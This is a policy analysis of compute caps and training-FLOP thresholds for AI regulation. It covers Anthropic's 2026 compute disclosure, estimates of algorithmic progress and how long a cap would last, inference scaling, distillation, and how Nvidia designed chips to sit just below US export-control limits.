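The draft's definition of a FLOP also accounts for numerical precision. A chip performs more operations per second with short, imprecise numbers than with longer, more exact ones. The draft counts either the raw number of operations or the equivalent number in 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so each operation still counts in full if a developer switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers.

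### Claude models below 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP

Anthropic disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year had taken less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, many of them considerably less. They included some that had advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, gave the figure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), an article mainly about pretraining loss as a possible basis for limits. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and chief architect, announced it on X at about the same time, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report.

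IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports McCandlish's view that compute had tracked the progress of the frontier less closely than outsiders expected, because many recent gains came from better algorithms. He still considered compute an important foundation for AI research, but said that a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs alone could miss capable models. He wanted regulators to also consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

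His example of a case the threshold missed was an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) had already reported in September that SB 53 did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI, and that Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote the law, considered this a mistake.

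When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called 10<sup>26</sup> a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10<sup>25</sup> for large developers, which would match the European figure. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. If he is right, 10<sup>26</sup> is a poor way to single out the most capable models, because two companies could build equally capable models and the duties would fall only on the less efficient company.

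### What the figure includes

SB 53 counts compute used for reinforcement learning, so a figure for pretraining alone would not settle whether a model fell below the law's threshold. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the disclosed figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. This was clarified on X, where McCandlish was discussing the disclosure.

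Anthropic did not claim that all its models were below 10<sup>26</sup>. In the same LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of the size of frontier models, pointed out that the wording allows the largest ones to be above it. Nesov guessed that these include Fable and Mythos, and probably Opus 5.5. (Fable 5.2 was Anthropic's strongest released model at the time.) The models below 10<sup>26</sup> would then include earlier versions of Opus, probably 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly 5.0. These are an outsider's guesses, but they fit the wording, and they suggest that the disclosure is more informative about models one step below Anthropic's best than about the best ones.

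Nesov's revised estimates also show how hard it is to apply a FLOP threshold from outside. Before the disclosure, Nesov had put the initial training of the Opus 4 models at 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which would have made them subject to SB 53. Afterwards Nesov considered a quarter of that figure, about 7.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Anthropic might have used the equivalent of 25,000 H100s instead of 50,000, and it might also have trained with 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones, which halves the number of operations a chip performs in a given time. Only the first change would mean that Anthropic had used less hardware. AI companies usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons, so a government without a reporting rule would have to rely on estimates like these.

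The size of that error makes it harder to claim that efficiency gains have made the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold outdated. Some of the models may have fallen below it because legislators relied on inflated estimates of what frontier models needed and set it too high. McCandlish's remarks about algorithms support the other explanation, that the compute needed for a given capability has fallen. Both are probably true. Either way, regulators have the same problem, because some frontier models fell below the threshold about a year after California adopted it to identify them.

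### What the disclosure means for caps

Suppose that one of these Claude models took 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. That is 50 times the limit in the MIRI draft and five times the limit in the Pause Button proposal, so both would have forbidden it. The Miotti and Aguirre drafts would have required a licence for it, but their bans start at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, twenty times as much. Whether the disclosure counts against a compute cap therefore depends on the cap. It counts against the two bans at 10<sup>27</sup> if their purpose is to hold AI below the frontier of 2026.

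The LessWrong discussion focused on another weakness, the risk of secret projects. backslashN called the figure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute. The example was Plan A, a proposal under which developers would publish their algorithmic advances. Plan A treats this as safe because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit those advances. If a frontier model needs less compute than Plan A assumes, danger could also come from smaller clusters, which inspectors are less likely to know about. Another user concluded that a pause under Plan A could not last as long as planned.

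A rough calculation supports this worry. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of its 16-bit speed performs about 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, so it would reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 2.5 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or a little under ten months. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites stop being reliable for detecting clusters below roughly this size. A government that could hide such a cluster for ten months could train a model with as much compute as most of the Claude models of 2026, although it would also need Anthropic's methods to get the same capability from that compute.

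Nesov was less alarmed and replied that the outcome depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. Nesov assumed that training Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Nesov thought a developer would still need about 10<sup>26</sup> to match it, even with the better training methods that became available during 2026, and more to match Fable 5.2. Nesov expected Anthropic to start training its next, larger model in January 2027, probably with about 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. If these guesses are right, a ban at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would have let Anthropic train every Claude model it released in 2026 but not the next one.

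## How long a compute cap lasts as algorithms improve

Better algorithms make any fixed compute cap weaker over time, and they probably help explain why most Claude models of 2026 took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Suppose governments set a cap at a thousandth of the compute that some dangerous capability needs today. The cap would keep the capability out of reach for about six years at the best-known estimate of algorithmic progress, about four at a newer one, and little more than two if the higher estimates are right. A cap could slow algorithmic progress, since researchers need compute to test new algorithms, but the evidence on this is mixed.

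### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is performance per FLOP of training compute. Researchers measure its growth by comparing how much compute developers needed to reach the same performance in different years.

Hernandez and Brown applied this method to image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They found that by 2019 developers could match the accuracy of AlexNet, a well-known neural network from 2012, with 1/44 of the computation. The computation needed therefore fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year on average.

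Researchers measure a language model's performance by its pretraining loss or its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Every model that predicts text has a loss, so researchers can use it to compare models built many years apart. But pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan points out, so an estimate of algorithmic progress based on it misses any improvement in that stage. Benchmark scores reflect all of training, but each benchmark is useful for only a few years, until the best models answer nearly everything correctly.

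### Estimates of the yearly gain

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues published the best-known estimate of algorithmic progress in 2024, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. According to EA Crux Project's *Algorithms (AI Capabilities)*, they analysed more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. This is a gain of 2<sup>12/8</sup> ≈ 2.8 times a year, usually rounded to 3. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, or yearly gains of 5.3 to 1.8 times. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites two similar figures, a guess of about 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of about 3 that other researchers derived from the falling price of using open models.

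The 2024 data end before developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, covered later models by combining 38 benchmarks into one scale. They assumed that each model has a single capability score and each benchmark a single difficulty, and estimated both from 1,324 results for 179 models. They then related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

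**C = k ln F + b**

The slope k measures how much capability rises when a developer uses more compute with the same methods, and b measures the quality of the methods. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Llama models, because Meta had trained the models in each family at several sizes with the same recipe. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer who only wants to match last year's capability can therefore cut compute by a factor of

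exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

The result depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 family implies a 4-fold annual gain, and the Llama 3.1 family a 20-fold one. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 was so different. Their full range runs from 1-fold, meaning no gain, to 50-fold.

By their figures, frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, and better algorithms alone could add about 0.3 a year at constant compute. This suggests that a freeze on compute would cut the pace of progress by a little under half, assuming that it didn't disrupt algorithmic research.

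MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by Scher, estimates a much higher gain of 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025, including improvements in training after pretraining. For each level of capability, Scher picked out the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them. The analysis leaves out proprietary models whose compute is unknown. A participant in the LessWrong discussion agreed that this was a weakness but expected it to make the estimate too low.

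*The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites a range of 3 to 60 times a year. The range is wide partly because the researchers measured different things. Scher's rate describes how quickly developers catch up with a capability already demonstrated. They can often do this by distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one. If everyone obeyed a cap, nobody would have built the dangerous model, so nobody could copy it. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models because the compute behind the stronger model isn't counted in the new model's total. Their estimate of 6 times a year is probably a better guide to how long a cap would last, although it's very uncertain.

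Some estimates are lower than Barnett's range. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a gain of about 1.6 times a year when model size and the amount of data stay fixed.

### The lifetime of a cap

Let R be the compute that a dangerous capability needs today, K the cap, and g the yearly gain in efficiency. After t years the capability needs R/g<sup>t</sup>. The cap stops working when this falls to K:

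R / g<sup>t</sup> = K, so **t = ln(R/K) / ln(g)**.

Suppose R is 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP and K is 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft treaty. The value of R is hypothetical, because nobody knows how much compute a given danger requires. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the cap holds for ln(1,000)/ln(3) = 6.91/1.10 ≈ 6.3 years. The table gives the lifetime in years for other rates and looser caps.

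| Yearly gain | Basis | Cap at 10<sup>24</sup> | Cap at 10<sup>25</sup> | Cap at 10<sup>26</sup> |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.6× | Gundlach, fixed model size and data | 14.7 | 9.8 | 4.9 |
| 3× | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | 6.3 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues (2025), central estimate | 3.9 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 20× | Ho and colleagues (2025), Llama 3.1 only | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 60× | MIRI, upper estimate | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

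Lowering a cap tenfold makes it last ln(10)/ln(g) years longer, whatever its starting level. This is 2.1 years at a gain of 3× a year but nine months at 20×. A tenfold error in R changes the duration by the same amount. If the capability turns out to need 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP instead of 10<sup>27</sup>, a cap at 10<sup>24</sup> lasts 4.2 years at the 3× rate instead of 6.3. The bans at 10<sup>27</sup> in the Miotti and Aguirre drafts would not stop this capability, since they permit a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

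Barnett concludes that governments would have to lower the threshold as efficiency improved, and would probably also need to restrict research if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. That timescale is right for a cap set close to the danger level. With a tenfold margin, the cap lasts seven months if efficiency improves 60-fold a year and nine months if it improves 20-fold. With a thousandfold margin and a yearly improvement of 3 to 6 times, governments would have several years before they needed to lower the threshold or restrict research.

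Efficiency gains also make a cap harder to enforce, because a violator needs fewer chips. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, then after two years a developer would need only about 280 chips (10,000/36) to match what a barely detectable cluster of 10,000 H100s can do in the same time today. After 3.6 years, 16 chips would be enough by this arithmetic, and the MIRI draft does not require anyone to declare a group that small. Memory and the speed of the links between chips might make it impractical to use so few, but the calculation suggests that enforcement could fail at about the same time as the cap itself. Barnett describes the extreme case, in which a single consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model and governments can no longer use compute to control AI.

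### Signs of faster progress

The formula assumes that g stays constant. If g rises, the cap expires sooner. Suppose efficiency grows by a factor of 3 a year for two years and by a factor of 9 a year after that. The first two years use up a factor of 9 of the thousandfold margin, and the remaining factor of 111 takes another ln(111)/ln(9) ≈ 2.1 years. The cap then lasts 4.1 years instead of 6.3.

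There is some evidence that progress has accelerated. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But the index measures what models can do, and developers could raise it in several ways besides training more efficiently.

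OpenAI's pretraining loss shows a much sharper change. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, published the perplexity, another way of expressing loss, of its models since GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The data cover 13 models, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast, after a break in February 2026.

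This does not mean that algorithmic efficiency is growing seven times faster, because the loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, and the published figures don't separate the two causes. Suppose that efficiency had been tripling every year, that this alone had been driving the loss down, and that every tenfold gain lowers the loss by the same amount. A fall seven times as steep would then require efficiency to grow by a factor of 3<sup>7</sup>, or about 2,200, each year. That is far above any of the estimates given earlier, so it's more likely that OpenAI also used much more compute or that several years of improvements arrived together.

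The LessWrong user gw argues for both in *gw's Shortform* (2026), writing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman had described Spud, the company's model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied all the improvements that had accumulated in the meantime, and then scaled up quickly with compute it had not been using. gw offers this as the default explanation and does not claim to have proved it. If it's right, the average rate over the whole period is a better guide to the future than the rate since February.

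Benchmarks also give less reason for alarm than the loss does. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR note of 5 December on why the loss breaks from its earlier trend while two capability indices, including Epoch's, do not. METR proposes, as a hypothesis, that models differ in how well they use a longer output, and says the note had less review than its usual reports. For now, the loss data are a reason to put more weight on the lower rows of the table, but they do not provide a new value of g.

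### How much research fits under a cap

A compute cap might last longer if it also makes better algorithms harder to discover. Barnett (2025) tested this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* by examining 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and their predecessors. For each innovation, he added up the FLOP used in all the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it, and noted the combined speed of the chips.

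The requirements were often small. The experiments behind the transformer, the design that modern language models are based on, took about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training compute, because they did the same mathematics faster and researchers only had to check the speed. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. Researchers tested ZeRO, which divides a large model among many chips, on a system about as fast as 50 H100s.

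Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a cap. About half would have been possible with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. About half would also have been possible with no more than eight H100s, which is half the MIRI draft's limit for undeclared chips. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

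His FLOP cap is stricter than the ones in the treaty proposals. It limits a researcher's total compute over a period, such as 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP a month, whereas the proposals limit the size of each training run. A laboratory under one of those treaties could legally run many small experiments, so even more of the 36 innovations would have been possible.

Barnett's figures understate the compute behind innovations, because papers report experiments that worked and he could not count the failed attempts behind them or much of the later work showing that an idea still worked at scale. He also had no data on innovations that companies kept secret. But the figures overstate the compute that research would need under a cap, because the researchers he studied were not trying to save it. Under a cap, they would run smaller experiments, abandon poor ideas sooner and look for methods that take little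 compute to test.

The total compute required for innovations that needed significant training compute also grew, by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, the median total will reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 2028, and the median hardware requirement will be about 1,000 H100s. Caps at those levels may then slow research, although they would have done little to slow it in the past.

If a cap blocked half of all innovations and every innovation contributed equally, the yearly gain would fall from 3 times to √3, or about 1.7 times, and the cap would last 12.6 years instead of 6.3. However, Barnett counted innovations without estimating how much each one contributed. If the blocked half included the most valuable ones, the cap would last even longer.

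### Innovations that pay off only at large scale

Some innovations save little or no compute in small training runs but a great deal in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. It might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10<sup>25</sup>. Under a cap, researchers might never notice such an innovation, and if they did, they couldn't use it at the scale where it helps most.

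*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, argues that scale-dependent innovations account for much of past progress. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated that pretraining efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed important innovations from small models, retrained the models and measured how much efficiency they lost. Those innovations explained less than a 10-fold gain. From other studies, the team estimated that the innovations they had not tested added less than another factor of 10, for a total of less than 100-fold. Over eleven years, a 22,000-fold gain works out to about 2.5 times a year, and a 100-fold gain to about 1.5. Experiments with models of different sizes showed that scale-dependent innovations could explain much of the gap between the two totals. The team's summary, *On the Origins of Algorithmic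 Progress in AI*, suggests that some of what looks like algorithmic progress may result from growing compute.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest post for Epoch's newsletter, describes how a University of Chicago team reached a similar conclusion from a literature review and a smaller set of experiments. The team trained a cut-down, 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2 with and without several well-known techniques. Three of them together reduced the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of about 3.5. Josephson contrasts this with gains of 10 to 50 times for the transformer at large scale, and suggests that innovations that depend on scale may account for about 99 per cent of the historical gain. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the team tested only one small model size and took the figures for large models from other work.

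If the small-scale rate of about 1.5 times a year applied under a cap, the cap in the example would last roughly 17 years. That is probably too optimistic for a cap at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A run of that size is far larger than the experiments in these studies, and innovations like the transformer already improve efficiency well below that scale. The cap would block only innovations that need larger runs.

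Davidson also thinks scale-dependence inflates current estimates only slightly. He guesses that AI companies compare each new model with what the previous year's methods would have achieved, so compute has grown only a few times between the two. In his example, again with invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to match the new model, so the gain appears to be 3.3 times. To remove the effect of scale, the company should run the new methods with the 2025 budget of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to match that result, the gain is 2.5 times.

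Davidson examines whether AI could rapidly improve itself with a fixed stock of chips, and a compute cap fixes the scale of training in much the same way. With his correction, the cap in the example would last 7.5 years instead of 5.7. The correction should be larger for the estimate of 3 times a year, because that estimate is based on eleven years in which training compute grew enormously.

DeepSeek's experience under American export controls shows how much a company can do with limited hardware. Josephson reports that the final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on more powerful chips for the largest Llama 3.1 model. Scarcity pushed the company to use a more efficient attention mechanism, mixture of experts and less precise numbers. But the most useful of these methods work best at large scale, and DeepSeek was not confined to the small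 scales at which many innovations stop working. Its run was still above the MIRI draft's limit.

AI models may also take over more of the research, and a cap on training compute would leave developers free to run their existing models as researchers. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, and attributes this mostly to AI, although the company's training compute was not growing any faster. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes this as evidence against the view that extra research effort achieves almost nothing without extra compute. It is weaker evidence about a cap, because Anthropic's training runs were still getting larger, and Davidson thinks algorithmic progress might be much slower if they stopped growing.

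## Gains that a count of training compute or chips does not register

Developers can make AI more capable in ways that add little or nothing to a model's training compute. They can let a finished model think for longer, give it better tools, or train it on the answers of a stronger model. The available data suggest that longer thinking can make up for a tenfold cut in training compute on some tests, but with diminishing returns. A count of chips has a different weakness, because it depends on how a government decides which chips to include. The United States chose a poor measure in October 2022, and by the following month Nvidia was selling a chip just outside the limit.

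### Inside and outside the training run

Greater algorithmic efficiency means that each reported FLOP in a training run produces more capability than it used to. Other gains come from outside the training run, so even a perfect record of training compute would not include them.

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call these "non-model gains" and divide them into three types. Inference gain comes from using more computation to run a finished model. Systems gain comes from the tools and software around the model, or from a little extra training for a narrow task. Asset gain comes from combining the model with something its developer never had, such as classified data. The team, from Google DeepMind and GovAI, was mainly concerned with the safety tests that companies run before release, but the same gains could weaken a compute cap.

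*Beyond Training* (2026) describes a growing view among researchers that training thresholds are useful for a first screening but can't work as a complete system. This matters less for a compute trigger, which only has to pick out models for closer attention, than for a cap with no other measures to back it up.

### Letting a finished model think longer

A reasoning model uses more computation when it writes out more steps. Developers can also have the model attempt a problem several times and choose the best answer. Neither method helped early language models much. Reinforcement learning then taught models to use long chains of reasoning productively.

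Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, warned that this could break the use of training thresholds. His rule of thumb, written as a formula, is

**effective training compute = training compute × (increase in inference)<sup>0.7</sup>**.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and then runs it with 10,000 times the usual computation. According to the formula, it would perform like a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> × 10<sup>2.8</sup> ≈ 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10<sup>27</sup>. The MIRI draft treaty would allow the training run, even though that figure is far above its limit. Ord acknowledged that many techniques stop benefiting from more computation at some point. But he expected that point to rise, because OpenAI had already shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much computation as its smallest reasoning model.

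During a fellowship at MIRI, Ruiloba Portilla tested this worry in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026). He matched public benchmark results with estimates of each model's training compute, grouped the results by how many tokens the models had used, and averaged the ten best scores in each group. The four benchmarks covered science questions, competition mathematics, expert-level questions from many fields, and reasoning about long documents. Scores rose as models used more tokens, then flattened. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens.

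Ruiloba Portilla also estimated how much extra reasoning makes up for a given reduction in training compute. To score 70 per cent on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while models trained with a tenth of that compute needed 1.6 million. He gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25 times, but the two token counts differ by only 14 times. Both figures fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's earlier estimate of 10 to 100 times.

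Ord's rule gives almost the same ratio, since replacing a tenfold difference in training compute would take about 27 (10<sup>1/0.7</sup>) times as much inference. Ord and Ruiloba Portilla therefore disagree mainly about how much training compute a developer can replace with inference. By Ord's rule, replacing a thousandfold difference would take about 19,000 times as much inference. Ruiloba Portilla found that the gains from longer thinking levelled off in every period he examined, and concludes that each level of training compute probably sets an upper limit on what longer thinking can achieve.

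Token counts overstate the extra computation a weaker model needs, however, because a smaller model performs fewer operations per token. If the weaker model has a third as many parameters, 14 times as many tokens take only about five times as much computation. Goemans and colleagues also report cases where the weaker model needed relatively few extra tokens. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

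The exchange rate also depends on the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open OpenAI models released on the same day, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. The larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench, which tests tool use in customer service. The larger model generally had the advantage on harder benchmarks. This is mildly reassuring for a cap, since the most dangerous abilities are probably among the hardest to reach, but the evidence comes from only two models.

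Models with more training compute may also be newer and better designed, and the wider analysis had too few results to separate the two effects. Ruiloba Portilla did not measure repeated attempts at the same problem. He found that the number of tokens at which scores peaked had generally grown over time, as Ord expected.

If letting a model think longer can replace a tenfold increase in training compute, it shortens the time a cap stays effective by as much as raising the cap tenfold would, or about two years if algorithmic efficiency triples each year. This is a one-time loss unless better techniques keep raising the point at which longer thinking stops helping.

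### Who pays for longer thinking

A model is trained once, but longer thinking uses more computation on every question. Ord points out that if each task takes 100 times as much computation, the chips that trained a model can handle only 1 per cent as many tasks at once. A cap on chip holdings would therefore limit the gain from longer thinking, even though a cap on training FLOP would not. A small group could still concentrate its chips on a few important problems.

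Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a widely used index of benchmarks also fell quickly, by a factor of 73 a year. The figure is shaky, since a different way of averaging gave 32,000, and leaving out one unusual group of results brought that down to 27. Some of the fall came from new models that need fewer tokens or have fewer parameters, and a cap might slow that part.

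*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference in any measure of compute, and cites a report that developers were already using about four times as much computation for inference as for training. Ord sees a difficulty in applying a threshold that includes inference. An inspector can apply a training threshold once to separate models that might be dangerous from those that are not. If inference is included, the same model could be below the threshold for one user and above it for another.

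### Training on a model's outputs

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the answers of a stronger model, the teacher, which someone else may have trained. If the teacher took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train and the student takes 10<sup>24</sup>, only the 10<sup>24</sup> counts as the student's training compute. The student may be much better than other models trained with the same compute because it benefits from the teacher's training.

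A cap would stop developers from training new teacher models above the limit, but they could still use existing ones, many of which anyone can download. Distillation could therefore bring many small models close to the best capabilities that existed before the cap, though it is much less clear that distillation could take them further.

Ord's second worry is that a model could use longer thinking to train its successor. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero worked in roughly this way. It started with a network that judged positions and suggested moves without looking ahead. The program then played 25,000 games against itself, using the network thousands of times to look ahead before each move. This search produced better moves than the network suggested on its own, so DeepMind trained the network to predict those moves directly. The improved network then guided the next round of search, and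 with each round it could immediately produce results that had previously taken a long calculation.

A language model could similarly produce many long solutions, and its developer could train the next model on the best of them. This is easiest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. The new training would add to the training total, but a rule that counts only the training run would leave out the computation that produced the solutions, because that is inference. The new model also needs less computation to solve such problems, because it no longer requires as much reasoning.

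The evidence that developers are doing this on a large scale is circumstantial. Ruiloba Portilla found that the size of models, relative to what a standard formula recommends for their training compute, was falling by about half every 15 months. Smaller models make it cheaper to produce training data, but they also make it cheaper to serve customers, which is reason enough to build them. He concludes that the conditions for the loop are in place but that public data can't show whether anyone has closed it.

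It is still the more serious of Ord's two worries for a cap, because even if one model's thinking plateaus, its successor might still go further.

### Tools, scaffolds and many copies

A scaffold is ordinary software that directs a model through a task. It might give the model a web browser, save its notes, run the programs it writes and return the error messages. Google's Big Sleep connects a language model to tools for reading and debugging code. Goemans and colleagues describe it as the first such system to find a previously unknown software vulnerability. They also say that a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in 2025. Building a scaffold takes skill and some computation for testing, but far less computation than training a frontier model. Once someone publishes the design, others can copy it freely.

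Running many copies helps most when it is easy to recognise success. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

If a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 63 per cent with 100 attempts and 99 per cent with 500. The extra attempts don't change the model or its training compute. In practice, attempts are not fully independent, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes, and the method fails if no one can tell the right answer from the wrong ones.

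The main objection is that the model still limits what a scaffold can do. Most of the impressive scaffolds, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier, so a cap that held back the models would also hold back the scaffolds. Goemans and colleagues accept this, but answer that more people can achieve something dangerous as widely available models and scaffolds improve, even if the best systems remain at the frontier. The objection is fairly strong for a cap, which is meant to restrain the frontier, but it is less reassuring about models that already exist.

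Asset gain may matter more under a treaty than for a company. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would. They consider the effect of secret military or biological data hard to estimate, since few people can test it. The governments that would sign a treaty hold such data, and they could use it with a model that complied fully with the cap.

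The same team expects further gains from putting models in robots, from models that keep learning after release, and from large numbers of AI systems interacting. Continued learning would be a particular problem for a count that stops at release.

### Training across many sites

Spreading a training run over many sites makes undeclared training harder to find, but it does not raise the yield per unit of compute. The developer still performs at least as many FLOP, and an honest declaration would include them all. Chips in a large run must regularly exchange results, so developers have preferred to put them in one building. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that reinforcement learning needs fewer of these exchanges, so it suits scattered sites better than pretraining does.

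Inference is even easier to divide, because chips working on separate questions don't need to communicate with each other. Ord expects that if more computation goes into inference, governments will find it harder to follow AI development by watching the largest data centres. The MIRI draft's definition of a cluster determines what the owner of scattered chips must declare, but inspectors still have to find the chips.

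### How Nvidia designed chips around an export limit

American export controls show what can go wrong when a government decides which chips to count. The controls require a licence for chips above a certain performance, but they do not cap how many chips China may own. Which chips need a licence therefore depends on how the rule measures performance.

The first version, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), covered only chips that reached limits on both processing speed and interconnect speed. The processing limit was 4,800, calculated as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. A chip reaches it with 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The limit on interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, was 600 gigabytes per second.

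Nvidia lowered the interconnect speed of its chips for China. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800*, the company began selling the A800 that November, a version of the A100 with interconnect speed cut from 600 gigabytes per second to 400. It later made the H800, a version of the H100 with about half the interconnect speed. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2023) notes that the versions for China kept the same peak processing performance. The H800 therefore scores the same as the H100 on the rule's first measure, nearly 16,000, which is more than three times the limit.

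| Chip | Interconnect speed | Processing score | Licence needed under 2022 rule | Licence needed under 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 GB/s | above 4,800 | yes | yes |
| A800 | 400 GB/s | same as A100 | no | yes |
| H100 | above 600 GB/s | nearly 16,000 | yes | yes |
| H800 | about half the H100's | same as H100 | no | yes |

This was legal, and Nvidia did it openly. A spokesperson told AI Business (*Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*) that the A800 "always meets the U.S. government's clear test". A slow interconnect hinders training because chips spend more time waiting for each other, but developers can partly compensate by organising the work differently. The Bureau concluded that chips its rule did not cover could provide "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models.

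The Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote its test for which chips need an export licence in October 2023. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped interconnect speed and kept the limit of 4,800 on a chip's processing score, which it called total processing performance. It also added performance density, which is the processing score divided by the area of the chip. A data-centre chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800, or if it scored at least 1,600 and had a density of 5.92 or more. Exporters had to notify the government in advance for a lower tier of chips.

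The density test is meant to stop buyers from replacing one powerful chip with several small ones. A chip that scores 4,800 and has an area of 800 square millimetres would have a density of 6. Three chips, each a third of that size, would score 1,600 each and fall below the main limit, but their density would still be 6, so the density test would apply to them.

Nvidia again designed chips to fit the new limits, the H20, L20 and L2. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, described them as "perfectly straddling the line" on both measures. This time Nvidia had to reduce the processing performance that the government wanted to restrict, so the chips' closeness to the limits is not a sign that the limits failed.

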